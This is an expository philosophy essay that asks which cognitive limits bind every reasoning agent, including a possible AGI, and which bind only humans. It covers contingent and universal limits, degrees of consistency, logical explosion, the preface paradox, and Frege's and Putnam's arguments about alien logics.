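# Which limits bind every reasoning agent, and which bind only humans

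## The question and the kinds of limit

A reasoning agent is anything that forms beliefs, draws conclusions from them and acts on the results. People are reasoning agents, some animals plausibly are too, and engineers are trying to build artificial ones. Every reasoner so far has had limits, such as forgetting, running out of time and missing things that follow from what it already believes. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how many of these limits bind every reasoner and how many bind only humans. The answer affects what to expect of an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an artificial system able to do at least the range of cognitive work that humans do.

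No reasoner can make a contradiction true. A door cannot be both shut and not shut, whatever a person or a machine believes about it. This looks like a *universal constraint*, one that holds for any reasoning agent, whatever it is made of. Other limits depend on the agent. Even the fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at only about a hundred metres a second, while a machine can send signals by radio at very nearly the speed of light. The slowness of nerves is a *contingent limit*, one that an agent has because of its particular body, history or design and that another agent could lack.

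Most familiar human limits are harder to classify. People can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, believe inconsistent things, take years to learn a profession, and cannot copy what they know into somebody else's head. It is an open question whether each of these limits binds every reasoning agent or only humans, and the answer depends partly on what it means to say that an agent "must" have a limit.

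### Three senses of "must"

The sentence "a reasoner must not contradict itself" has at least three readings. They differ in what happens when somebody does it anyway.

- *Impossibility.* Nothing can violate the requirement, so nobody has to enforce it.
- *A condition of agency.* Something can fail the requirement, but whatever fails it does not count as a reasoning agent.
- *A norm.* An agent can break the requirement and remain an agent, at a cost, usually in false beliefs or failed plans.

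The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* explains the difference between a norm and a condition of agency by comparing traffic law with chess. Someone who ignores traffic laws is still driving, but someone who keeps ignoring the rules of chess, even after criticism, is no longer playing chess. An illogical person is thinking badly if logic resembles traffic law, but if logic resembles chess, someone who is illogical enough isn't thinking.

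There is also a mixed case. Leech (2017), in *The Normativity of Kant's Logical Laws*, points out that an outfield footballer who punches the ball towards goal is still playing football, because the punch counts as an illegal move. A twelve-line poem, by contrast, is not a sonnet at all. Leech calls rules of the football kind constitutive norms and reads Kant's laws of logic this way. On that view, an agent must be answerable to logic in order to think at all, but can still sometimes break its laws. It is hard to say exactly what being answerable involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from William Taschek's suggestion that a thinker needs the capacity to recognise logical mistakes, perhaps with prompting. Christopher Cherniak's minimal consistency is a similar but more definite proposal, on which an agent would remove some of the inconsistencies that arise in its beliefs.

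A single inconsistent person shows why the sense matters. In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis gave himself as an example. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant within 20 degrees. These beliefs cannot all be true, because a street and a railroad that fit the first two descriptions differ in direction by at least 50 degrees.

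Lewis's case involved nothing impossible, because the actual directions of the street and the railroad never matched all three of his beliefs. He did break a norm, and he was mistaken as a result. He later concluded that both ran roughly northeast–southwest, so two of his three beliefs had been false. Yet he was plainly an agent the whole time. He explains that his beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him in different situations, that no one fragment contained the whole contradiction, and that he changed his mind when the fragments came together.

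Full consistency cannot be a condition of agency, because Lewis was an agent and his beliefs about Nassau Street were inconsistent. A weaker condition, such as being able to repair inconsistencies, still might be. Anyone who argues that an AGI must have consistent beliefs because contradictions are impossible confuses two senses of "must", since the impossibility of contradictions in the world doesn't prevent an agent from having inconsistent beliefs about it.

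Lewis was certain that no truth could have a true negation, but Graham Priest and Richard Routley had proposed that some sentences are both true and false. One possible example Lewis lists is a university department that, by mistake or mischief, declares a dissertation both accepted and not accepted. If both declarations succeeded, the department would have made a contradiction true. Lewis rejected the proposal but declined to argue against it, conceding that his opponents had called so much into question that he had no undisputed premises to argue from. Nearly everyone agrees with him about ordinary things such as doors and railroads. Still, the clearest candidate for a universal constraint rests on a principle that Lewis did not claim he could prove to a sceptic.

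### Where limits come from

It also helps to ask what produces a limit. There are five main sources: mathematics, physics, finite resources, biology, and training or design.

Mathematical limits apply most widely. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed (2021) writes that an AGI will probably escape the biological limits that bind people. He adds in a footnote that no agent, even with infinite computing power, could solve the halting problem, which asks for a single method that decides, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop.

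Physics limits anything that has hardware. Roman Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) lists the speed of light, quantum noise and the gravitational constant among the factors that set ultimate bounds on computation, and he holds that no future hardware will overcome them. Unlike the halting result, these bounds depend on the laws of this universe, but the difference has no practical importance for anyone building a machine.

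An agent runs short of resources long before it reaches those outer bounds. A *finite agent* is one with bounded memory, time and energy, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, every known cognitive agent is finite. Cherniak used the term "finitary predicament" for this situation, in which agents face limits on information because they have bodies, sit in one place and work in a physical environment. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further, describing limits on bandwidth, energy and computation as logical preconditions of any physical processing system. "Logical" seems too strong, since the limits follow from being physical, but it is hard to see how a physical processor could lack any of the three.

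Humans' particular limits come from their biology. Human eyes, for example, respond only to light between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith argues that human cognitive abilities are nowhere near any hard limit, and that some or all of the brain's constraints would not apply to other possible systems. He points to the variation among people and across species, and to machines that already match or beat humans at calculation, game-playing and image recognition. This is good evidence that particular abilities can exceed human levels, but weaker evidence that one system could exceed them in every ability at once.

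Limits from training and design are specific to individual agents or families of agents. A person who learned arithmetic only in Roman numerals will struggle with long division, and a translation program that was never trained on Basque will not be able to translate it. More training or a different design can remove such limits.

An online essay on the space of possible agents divides the constraints differently, into those from "thinghood", natural selection and reason. Thinghood constraints come from the need to persist as a distinct thing. An agent has to be closed off enough from its surroundings to hold together, but open enough to take in food and information. Natural selection can work only on what earlier selection left behind, so a lineage's past limits how it can evolve. Reason supplies rules of inference and choice that hold whatever the physical world is like. The three come in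 that order in agents that arise without a designer, but someone building an agent from scratch need not follow it. The scheme is tentative and only partly matches the five sources. Thinghood looks like a condition of agency, and much of what selection leaves behind is contingent. Finite resources have no category of their own, which is a drawback because many of the difficult cases come from them.

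### Changing the substrate

The *substrate* of an agent is the physical material and machinery that carries out its reasoning. We can test whether a limit is contingent by keeping the task fixed, changing the substrate, and checking whether the limit remains. Most people cannot multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their heads because they lose track of the intermediate results. A computer can store those results, so the limit is contingent. The halting problem remains unsolvable when the substrate changes, so that limit is not contingent. The task has to stay fixed because a machine can otherwise seem to escape a limit by doing an easier task. For example, a program that correctly determines whether each of a million chosen programs halts has not solved the halting problem, which requires a correct answer for every program.

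*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication, and notes that machines need not face these limits in the same way. A person learns from well under a million hours of experience. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, which Griffiths likens to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. A person also has one brain of fixed capacity and cannot transfer its contents directly, whereas engineers can add processors to a machine and copy what one system has learned into another.

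When the substrate changes, these limits can keep their form but change in value. The form of a memory limit is that memory is finite, and its value is how much memory there is. Limited time carries over only in part, because GPT-3's data was finite but enormous. George Miller's work in 1956 put human short-term memory at about seven items, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes later work suggesting perhaps four. An AGI would also have a finite memory because it would be a physical thing, but that doesn't tell us how many items its memory would hold.

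| Human limit | Does the form stay in another substrate? | Does the human value stay? |
|---|---|---|
| No method solves the halting problem | Yes | There is no value to vary |
| Signals take time to travel | Yes | No, machines can use much faster signals |
| Short-term memory holds about four to seven items | Yes, any physical memory is finite | No |
| Eyes detect light from 400 to 700 nanometres | Yes, every sensor has some range | No |
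| People cannot copy knowledge directly from one brain to another | No, engineers can copy what a system has learned | Does not arise |

A limit that disappears under the test was contingent, but one that remains may be universal or may depend on something the change left alone. Suppose engineers simulated a human brain, neuron by neuron, on a very fast computer. The simulated person would think faster but would presumably still lose track after a handful of items, because that limit lies in how the brain is organised, which the simulation preserves. This would not show that every reasoner has a short-term memory of that size.

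A limit that survives the test therefore needs a further argument to show that it binds every reasoning agent. That argument could rest on a theorem, a law of physics, or a demonstration that anything without the limit would not be an agent. The contemporary philosopher Reza Negarestani has taken up the third approach, which comes from Kant.

### Generalising from one example

Humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so it is hard to tell which human features general intelligence needs. A linguist who knew only Finnish would have similar trouble saying which of its fifteen cases a language needs.

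Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, accepts the sample of one and tries to manage it with a criterion of necessity. He keeps a candidate constraint only if a system without the relevant property would fail to acquire and use competences across some non-trivial class of domains. He also requires support from at least two independent traditions of evidence, and draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics.

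The criterion is the right one, but it is hard to apply because judging that a system would fail without some property takes knowledge of systems other than humans, which we lack. Requiring two traditions helps less than it might, because anthropology, law and economics all study people and their institutions and could easily agree about a human peculiarity. Bakshi cut thirty candidates to twenty-three by merging entries that overlapped, so the necessity criterion does not appear to have removed any. He fairly describes the result as a map of candidates.

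Human intelligence, the one example, may also be less general than it looks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can perform, since there would be no point in including others. People therefore appear general on a scale designed around human abilities. Chollet raises the possibility that human general intelligence is a broad but still fairly specialised ability.

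The word "undisputed" matters because several people now claim a second example. In a *Nature* commentary of February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that generally intelligent artificial systems already exist "by reasonable standards", a phrase quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* According to Erika Johnson's University of California account, they take humans as paradigm examples but consider many qualities of human cognition inessential. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman made similar claims in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition, test or threshold. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with software tailored to the benchmark, and 62.7% with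 neutral software. The benchmark's organisers said that even saturating it would not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

If Chen and his colleagues are right that present language models are general intelligences, the models are still not an independent second example, because they learned largely from human writing. Any limit they share with people may have come from that text. It is more informative when they lack a human limit, because a single general intelligence without that limit shows that not every general intelligence must have it, whatever the model was trained on.

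## What avoiding contradiction requires of a reasoner

A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them can be true together. An agent can have inconsistent beliefs, as Lewis did about Nassau Street. It is less clear how many inconsistencies, and what kinds, an agent can have before it stops being a reasoner.

An *explicit* inconsistency is a belief together with its denial (*p* and not-*p*), such as believing that a shop is open and also that it isn't. A *tacit* inconsistency is a set of beliefs that can't all be true, even though none is the denial of another. Someone might believe that the shop is open (*p*), that if it is open then its lights are on (if *p* then *q*), and that its lights are off (not-*q*). Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Finding a tacit inconsistency takes inference, which is a single step in this example but can be thousands of steps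 in others.

### How a contradiction spreads

In classical logic, the system most textbooks teach, a contradiction implies every other statement. Logicians call this rule *explosion*, and it follows from two rules that look harmless. The first says that if a statement is true, so is any "or" statement that includes it. The second says that if an "or" statement is true and one side of it is false, the other side is true. Take someone who believes both that the shop is open and that it is not:

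1. The shop is open. (A belief)
2. The shop is not open. (Another belief)
3. The shop is open or Napoleon died in Peru. (From line 1, by the first rule)
4. Napoleon died in Peru. (From lines 2 and 3, by the second rule)

Nothing in the derivation depends on Napoleon, so it would work for any other statement, including that he did not die in Peru. A reasoner can also derive any statement from a tacit inconsistency, after some extra steps. Someone with the three beliefs about the shop and its lights can infer that the lights are on, which contradicts the belief that they are off, and then use the same derivation.

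People with contradictory beliefs about a shop's opening hours do not go on to form beliefs about Napoleon. They have no reason to reach line 3, because people mostly draw inferences that might be useful, and nobody needs to know that either the shop is open or Napoleon died in Peru. Line 4 would be a bad inference even for someone who had reached line 3, because it depends on the shop not being open, and the only ground for line 3 was that the shop is open. Anyone who noticed both thoughts would do better to check whether the shop is open.

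Often, though, people do not have both thoughts in mind. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak (1983) explains that nearly all of a person's beliefs are inactive in long-term memory, and that a person can reason only with the few in short-term memory. In his example, a man called Smith holds a lit match near the opening of a gasoline tank to see whether it is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite gasoline and that his match has a flame, but he has filed the first belief under ways of starting fires and the second under ways of getting light, so he never connects them. Contradictory beliefs can likewise be harmless because the person never brings them together. Cherniak notes that other agents might not fit this model of memory, so this barrier to explosion is contingent. An agent that could survey all its beliefs at once would have to rely on good sense about which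 inferences to draw.

Some philosophers have argued that explosion is not a law of logic because people sometimes have inconsistent beliefs, and it is false that they may then believe anything they please. Steinberger (2016) states this argument in *Explosion and the normativity of logic*. The argument needs a principle that connects what follows from people's beliefs with what they ought to believe. According to Pinder, in *A normative argument against explosion*, Steinberger examined the candidate principles and concluded that none of them makes the argument work.

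*Explosion and reasoning* (Sgaravatti, 2025) examines Pinder's own version, which uses a weaker principle, that people have a *defeasible* reason, one that other reasons can outweigh, to believe whatever follows from their beliefs. On this principle, since the muddled shopper has no reason at all to believe that Napoleon died in Peru, that claim cannot follow from the shopper's beliefs. The weaker principle still seems too strong. Every statement follows from itself, so merely believing something, however carelessly, would give a person a reason to believe it. Some logics do without explosion, but the good sense of ordinary reasoners is weak evidence for them, because explosion is not a rule about what to believe.

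### Logic and changing one's mind

Harman (1984) argued in *Logic and Reasoning* that philosophers tend to confuse reasoning with proof. A proof only adds conclusions to its premises, whereas reasoning changes one's beliefs and can remove them as well as add them.

Suppose a cook believes that any cake is done after forty minutes in the oven, and that her cake has been in for forty minutes. These beliefs imply that the cake is done, but she opens the oven and finds batter. She cannot be right about all three of the rule, the time and the batter. Logic doesn't require her to believe that the cake is done, nor does it determine which belief she should drop, so she needs to know something about clocks and ovens to decide.

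The principle that people ought to believe everything their beliefs imply is therefore false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several further objections to it, many of them Harman's. A person who followed the principle would fill their memory with useless conclusions, such as "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly." They might also have to believe a theorem of arithmetic whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. The philosopher John Broome pointed out that everyone would also be obliged to believe whatever they already believe, since every statement implies itself.

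The gap between what follows from an agent's beliefs and what it should believe isn't peculiar to humans. The complaints about useless conclusions and enormous proofs depend on limited resources, since an agent with unlimited memory and time could store the trivia and finish the proof. But even that agent would face the cook's problem. When a conclusion looked wrong, it would have to choose between accepting the conclusion and giving up a premise, and logic alone would not determine which. Broome's objection would also remain, because a large memory doesn't make a careless belief any better.

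These objections don't apply to a more modest principle, that a person ought not to believe some premises while disbelieving what they imply. The principle forbids a combination of beliefs but doesn't specify which one to change, so the cook can satisfy it by doubting her clock.

Harman accepts "Avoid inconsistency!" as a principle, but only other things being equal. Someone who discovers an inconsistency may see no good way to remove it, or have no time to look for one, and should then sometimes live with it and try to keep it from affecting anything else. He thinks most people should treat many paradoxes this way. For example, removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains plainly does. Most people can't say where the reasoning goes wrong, and they sensibly keep talking about heaps. In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, Harman (2011)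 adds that looking for inconsistencies takes so much time and effort that an agent with limited resources should not normally do much of it.

### How much consistency an agent needs

Harman's exceptions concern what a person ought to do. They leave open how inconsistent something could be and still have beliefs. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, answers that question by starting from the fact that people successfully predict one another. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes wants to find a photograph his opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". The opponent runs straight to the photograph. Holmes could predict this because he knew his opponent wanted to keep the photograph and believed fire would destroy it. Cherniak then considers how consistent an agent must be for such predictions to work.

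If an agent could tolerate every inconsistency, Holmes could not predict anything his opponent would do. An opponent who believed that fire destroys photographs might also believe that it doesn't, and act on the second belief. Forbidding only explicit contradictions would not help, because the opponent could still have other beliefs that implied the photograph was safe from fire, and act on those.

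Cherniak gives three reasons to reject the requirement that an agent remove every inconsistency that arises. First, people do not conclude that someone has no beliefs because two of that person's beliefs conflict. Second, an agent that met the requirement would find much of mathematics trivial, unless it avoided inconsistency by believing very little. The requirement would therefore imply that no human has beliefs, and it would be impossible to use people's beliefs to predict their behavior. Third, an agent with limited time would be foolish even to try to meet the requirement, since it would usually have something more urgent to do.

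A reasoner need only meet minimal consistency, which requires it to remove some inconsistencies but not necessarily all. The argument against requiring more applies to an AGI as well as to humans, because both are finite. Cherniak points out that even a creature with the resources of the entire galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would be finite and fall short of ideal rationality.

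Cherniak gives a parallel argument that an agent must make some useful inferences from its beliefs in order to have them. Imagine someone who is said to believe that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that she is standing below the dam and would drown. She wants to live, but she never concludes that the dam will break, so she never runs, except perhaps on a whim. If she made no useful inferences from any of her supposed beliefs, they would not guide anything she did, and Cherniak concludes that she would not have them.

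Suppose she also believes that the dam will hold, which makes her beliefs tacitly inconsistent. If she would tolerate any number of such conflicts, an observer couldn't predict whether she would run or stay. A single conflict wouldn't make her that unpredictable. Many people believe that their house is safe and also believe things that imply it isn't.

The argument has a gap, because it moves from what makes beliefs useful for prediction to what it takes to have them. Perhaps a creature could have chaotic beliefs that were useless for prediction. But it is unclear what would make one of its internal states a belief about the dam if that state had no regular connection with what the creature did or said about the dam. Until someone explains that, Cherniak's conclusion seems more plausible than the alternative.

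#### The case for a stricter standard

Cherniak was arguing against W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and the early Daniel Dennett, whom he reads as requiring ideal consistency. Their best argument starts from the fact that nobody can observe another person's beliefs directly. An interpreter has to work out from behaviour both what a stranger's words mean and what the stranger thinks, and can do this only by assuming that the stranger mostly makes sense. Quine held that a fair translation preserves the laws of logic. If villagers seem, in translation, to agree that it is both raining and not raining, the translator has probably misunderstood a word.

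Davidson applied similar reasoning to preferences. He doubted that anything could clearly show that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* all at once, because preferences make sense only against a background of attitudes that fit together. Dennett objected that any standard below perfection would be arbitrary, since nothing would determine where to set it.

The problem of interpretation is a good reason to require a lot of consistency, but not complete consistency. An interpreter needs most of the pattern to fit, and once it does, an inconsistency can be the best explanation of what someone says and does. Cherniak thinks that people's preferences are often inconsistent in this way. He answers Dennett that the standard depends on the psychology of the particular subject. People are more likely to make easy inferences than hard ones, and more likely to connect beliefs that they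 are thinking about at the same time. If a trumpeter is thinking both that he is playing and that playing will anger the landlord, it would be bizarre for him not to conclude that the landlord will be angry. Failing to draw that conclusion would be quite ordinary if he wasn't thinking about the landlord.

The disagreement may be smaller than Cherniak suggests. Davidson explicitly asks only for "a large degree of rationality and consistency", and Cherniak infers the stricter demand from what Davidson says about preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both Davidson and Dennett, in their later books, among those who require a thinker to be at least minimally sensitive to logic.

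Cherniak's answer to Dennett also makes the standard vary from one kind of agent to another. He leaves open whether there is any inference that every believer must be able to make, even the one from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q*. So every agent must repair some inconsistencies, but there may be none that every agent must repair. An AGI with a memory unlike ours might easily notice a different set of conflicts than people do.

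#### Obvious and hidden inconsistencies

"Some but not all" is vague, and later writers have tried to say which inconsistencies an agent must avoid. In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek interprets Cherniak as saying that a minimally rational person can have hidden inconsistencies but not blatant ones. In one example, Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is on Wednesday. He hasn't put the two together, and after looking in his diary he believes that he is free on Wednesday evening. His beliefs are inconsistent, but he does not hold the absurd belief that he is free that evening and has to be at the party.

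Hoek shows that this distinction collapses if people automatically believe the conjunction of everything they believe. Joe, like anyone else with inconsistent beliefs, would then believe a single contradictory statement. A theory of minimal consistency therefore has to allow beliefs to stay separate. Lewis's fragments allow this, but Hoek objects that they separate beliefs too thoroughly to be useful for prediction, which was the theory's purpose. If a person can believe something in one fragment and deny it in another, an observer who knows what she believes can't infer anything about what she doesn't believe.

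His own proposal treats each belief as an answer to a question, and requires a minimally rational person's answer to a large question to match their answers to the smaller questions it contains. For example, someone with views on how old Alice and Bob are, and on how old Bob and Carmen are, has to give Bob the same age both times. Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street could pass this test as long as he never considered the directions of the street and the railroad together. Once he did, he would need an answer that fit all three of his beliefs, which is impossible.

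This is more definite than "some but not all", and it plausibly explains which conflicts people usually notice. But it is too strict as a condition of having beliefs. A man who puts Bob's age at forty when buying a birthday card and at forty-one when filling in a form has made a mistake about Bob, though he still has beliefs about him.

### The author who expects a mistake

So far, the inconsistencies have come from bad memory, lack of time or failure to notice something. In the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, an inconsistency arises from careful thinking. Suppose a historian writes a book that makes 100 claims. She has checked each one and is 99 per cent sure of it, and the claims are independent, so an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. The probability that all of them are true is

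0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The probability of at least one error is therefore about 0.63. With 500 such claims it would be above 0.99, and she would be surer that the book contained a mistake than she was of any single claim. It seems reasonable for her to believe each claim and also to say in the preface that at least one is false, even though these beliefs cannot all be true.

She could restore consistency by giving up one of the claims, but this would probably make her beliefs worse. Even if the book of 100 claims definitely contains an error, each claim still has about a 98.4 per cent chance of being true, so she would almost certainly be giving up a true one.

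Cherniak points out that the number of claims matters. It is absurd to say "*p*, and *p* is false", and little better to say "*p* and *q*, and one of them is false", but a person can reasonably admit that something among all their beliefs is false. He explains this partly by memory. People have too many beliefs to list, and they store them in separate files, so their beliefs are very probably inconsistent already and one more conflict does little harm. The historian's case doesn't depend on memory, though. A reasoner who could see all 500 claims at once, and see that they were consistent, would still have to expect an error, because each claim is slightly uncertain. The paradox arises for any reasoner that forms many beliefs on less than conclusive evidence, so an AGI with perfect recall would face it too.

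It is possible to avoid the paradox by replacing belief with degrees of confidence. Nothing is inconsistent about being 99 per cent confident in each claim and 37 per cent confident in all of them together. Hartry Field has proposed a rule for how logic constrains confidence. If *n* premises imply a conclusion, then a person's confidence in the conclusion should be at least

(the sum of the confidences in the premises) − (*n* − 1).

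With two premises at 0.99 each, confidence in the conclusion should be at least 0.98. With 100 such premises the minimum is 0, because the doubts of 0.01 about each can add up to 1, so the rule permits the historian any degree of doubt about the conjunction of her claims. Harman objects that finite creatures can reason with probabilities only in special cases, because the memory and computation required can grow exponentially. If he is right, a finite reasoner will have to treat many things as simply true, and the paradox will arise again.

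Consistency is still useful to a historian who says in her preface that she expects the book to contain an error somewhere. Suppose a reader points out that a general dies in 1812 in the second chapter and leads a cavalry charge in 1815 in the seventh. The historian can't dismiss this by pointing to her preface, because the reader has found specific claims to check, and checking them against the records will probably improve the book. The inconsistency between the preface and the rest of the book doesn't help her choose which claims to check. She can therefore use consistency to guide each revision even though she never expects her beliefs to be completely consistent.

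Niko Kolodny explains the difference between these two cases more radically. He argues that there is no separate requirement to be consistent, only a requirement to believe what the evidence supports. Evidence cannot support both that the general died in 1812 and that he was alive in 1815, so at least one of those beliefs must be unsupported. In the preface case, the evidence supports every one of the historian's beliefs. If Kolodny is right, a conflict like the one over the general matters because it is a sign of an unsupported belief. People would have much the same reason to investigate it whether or not he is right.

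### Which sense of "must" applies

A reasoner can plainly hold inconsistent beliefs, so avoiding contradiction could be a condition of being an agent, a norm that agents should follow, or both. Philosophers who study *structural rationality*, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, disagree about how far the two overlap. Typical structural requirements are not to believe both *p* and not-*p*, and to intend whatever one believes is necessary for one's goals.

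Daoust's *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality* sets out and criticises Alex Worsnip's test for when attitudes clash. Attitudes clash if it is part of their nature that anyone who had them all, and was fully aware of having them, would be disposed to give at least one up. Lewis was not fully aware of his divided beliefs, so he could keep them without being an exception. Someone fully aware that she believed both that the shop was open and that it was not would presumably feel some pressure to change her mind. If she felt none, it would be doubtful that she believed both. The historian is also fully aware of her beliefs but feels no pressure to drop any, so by this test they do not clash, even though they are inconsistent.

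Daoust replies that being aware of a conflict need not dispose someone to repair it. He imagines Anna, who knows that something has a probability of 0.6 but cannot bring her confidence in it below 0.8. The laws of probability would require her confidence that it is false to be 0.2, but she would be more accurate at 0.4. Measured by squared distance from the truth, her total expected error is 0.52 at 0.4 and 0.56 at 0.2. Anna knows all this and would rightly leave the conflict alone.

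A similar case with plain beliefs might be a nervous passenger who believes, on good evidence, that her plane won't crash and cannot stop believing that it will, though it is natural to say that she fears a crash without really believing in one. Anna's case shows that fixing a conflict can leave an agent worse off, but it is weaker evidence that someone could knowingly believe a flat contradiction and feel no pull to resolve it.

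To count as an agent, then, a reasoner need only be disposed to repair some of its conflicts, especially obvious ones that it has in view. Consistency as a norm requires more. Cherniak makes the same distinction for inferences. A person must make some of the inferences that seem useful in order to have beliefs at all, but being rational in practice requires making all the useful ones that are feasible. A mathematician who proves a result and then forgets to use it two pages later falls short of the second standard, though she still has beliefs about mathematics.

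The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a still stricter norm, on which full consistency is an ideal and better reasoners come closer to it by having fewer inconsistent beliefs. But an agent could also come closer by believing less. An agent with a single belief that did not contradict itself would be perfectly consistent, and the historian could become more consistent by giving up claims that are almost certainly true. A more sensible norm would require an agent to repair the conflicts that it can find and that matter to it, when the repair is worth the effort. An AGI with more memory and time than a person could find and repair more conflicts, so the same norm would require more of it.

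## Whether every reasoner must use the same logic

An agent that repairs conflicts among its beliefs has to recognise some combinations of beliefs as conflicts. People and machines with different memories could notice different conflicts and still agree that something was a conflict once somebody pointed it out. The difference would be deeper if another reasoner's logic allowed combinations that ours forbids.

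In the foreword to an 1893 book, now available in English as *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (2013), the German logician Gottlob Frege asked what we should say about beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. He was attacking logicians, Benno Erdmann in particular, who treated the laws of logic as part of human psychology. According to *The Reasoning of Other Cultures and Past Cultures* (Broadview Press, 2011), such beings would presumably reject laws like "if A and B, then A", and the difference would show in their actions. One of them might agree that a soup is hot and salty, deny that it is hot, and burn its tongue.

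Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. He wrote that a psychological logician could only say that their laws hold for them and ours hold for us. Frege himself would say they had a "hitherto unknown kind of madness". He distinguished the claim that every object is identical with itself from the claim that people in 1893 cannot take an object to be different from itself. Evidence about people's minds could refute the second claim, but it has no bearing on the first.

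We could describe Frege's beings as reasoners who make mistakes, as reasoners with a different but equally good logic, or as creatures that only seem to reason. The second description is the hardest to make sense of. Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, finds in Frege a dilemma for it. Suppose the beings claim that an object can differ from itself. If their claim conflicts with ours, the two cannot both be true, and that is a fact about logic that doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. If the claims don't conflict, the beings haven't disagreed with us, and their utterances differ from ours only as sounds, like the moos of two cows. The psychological logician's theory has a further problem, since by its own standard it would be true only for minds like ours.

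This is a good argument against the view that logic is true for some minds and not for others, but it doesn't rule out a creature that regularly breaks the laws of logic. An observer can use her own logic to describe a creature that violates it, as a teacher uses correct arithmetic to describe a pupil's mistakes.

Frege did not clearly say whether beings who reject a law of logic would be mistaken or would not be thinking at all. He wrote that we can suppose such beings exist, but cannot suppose that they are right to reject the law. He said he would neither dispute nor endorse the view that anyone who discards such a law must eventually stop making judgements. His interpreters still disagree, and *Logical Aliens?* (2022) defends the view that the beings would be mistaken. The answer probably depends on how much they get wrong. A being that denied one law and otherwise reasoned well would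 be making a mistake. If a being always accepted "A and B" while denying A, we would have to ask whether its word for "and" meant "and".

### Translating a stranger's logic

Quine held that a fair translation preserves the laws of logic, which gives a reason to doubt that anyone could find beings like those Frege imagined. Suppose a translator decides that a village's word *ong* means "or". The villagers agree that it is raining but deny that it is raining *ong* snowing, and they accept *ong* sentences only when they accept both halves. On this translation they deny one of the simplest laws of logic, that an "or" statement is true if either half is true, so it is far more likely that *ong* means "and".

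In Quine's view, a logician who accepts both a sentence and its negation no longer uses "not" to mean negation, and so has changed the subject instead of denying the law of contradiction. Conant traces the underlying idea to Frege, who thought that people can recognise a disagreement only if they share a background that determines what counts as one.

Retranslation works less well when the strangeness shows in what people do. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined people who sell timber by the area of ground it covers, whatever the height of the pile. If somebody spreads a tall pile out flat, they call it more wood and charge more for it. A translator could decide that their phrase for "more wood" means "wood covering more ground", which would make their pricing odd but not their logic. But suppose they also buy a flattened pile to build a bigger house, and are surprised each time they run out of planks.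 The new translation wouldn't explain this, and it would be better to say they are wrong about wood.

The argument is therefore strong for logic so obvious that nearly everyone accepts it, but weak for anything more difficult. It also concerns only what a translator could have good evidence for, so a creature might still have a logic that no human could ever recognise as one, although it is hard to say what would then make it a logic.

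### A principle nobody could rationally give up

For years Hilary Putnam agreed with Quine that it could be rational to give up any belief, including a law of logic. He reasoned by analogy with geometry. Before general relativity, most people could not conceive of a space that was finite but had no boundary, and then physicists found good reasons to think the universe might be one. Putnam thought some future Einstein might give us equally good reasons to accept contradictions.

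Putnam (1978), in *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth*, argued that there was an exception. His "minimal principle of contradiction" is that not every statement is both true and false. This is much weaker than the usual principle, that no statement is, and it allows for odd cases in areas like quantum physics. Nobody could have described in advance the theory that replaced Euclid's geometry, but we already know that a theory replacing the minimal principle would have to consist of every statement together with its negation. It would predict, for example, that Putnam's hand has five fingers, that it has seven, and that it doesn't have five.

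Putnam considers whether a contradiction can count as a prediction. He imagines telling an audience that the sheet of paper in a box is a colour they have never seen. They cannot picture the colour, but they would know it was new if they saw it, so he has made a real prediction. It is different if he tells them the sheet is red all over and also not red. They understand the words but know that nothing they could see would make the statement true.

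Someone might accept the words "every statement is both true and false" but refuse to apply them to any particular statement. Putnam calls this playing verbal games, because such a person would not mean what we mean by the words. He also rejects the idea that people made the principle that not every statement is both true and false hold by adopting rules for the word "not". If every statement were both true and false, it would be true that the rules made the principle true and also true that they didn't, so the principle must already hold before any convention can make anything true.

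He was less sure of his conclusion than this suggests, and published the paper with two notes that disagree. In the earlier note he proposed that people could give up the principle without denying it, by giving up the concepts of truth and falsity. Intuitionist mathematicians do something like this when they replace truth with proof. In the later note he replied that one belief would still be safe, that if we keep the ordinary notions of truth and falsity, then not every statement is both true and false. He added that it could never be rational to adopt a rule that lets a reasoner infer any statement from any premises, or from none.

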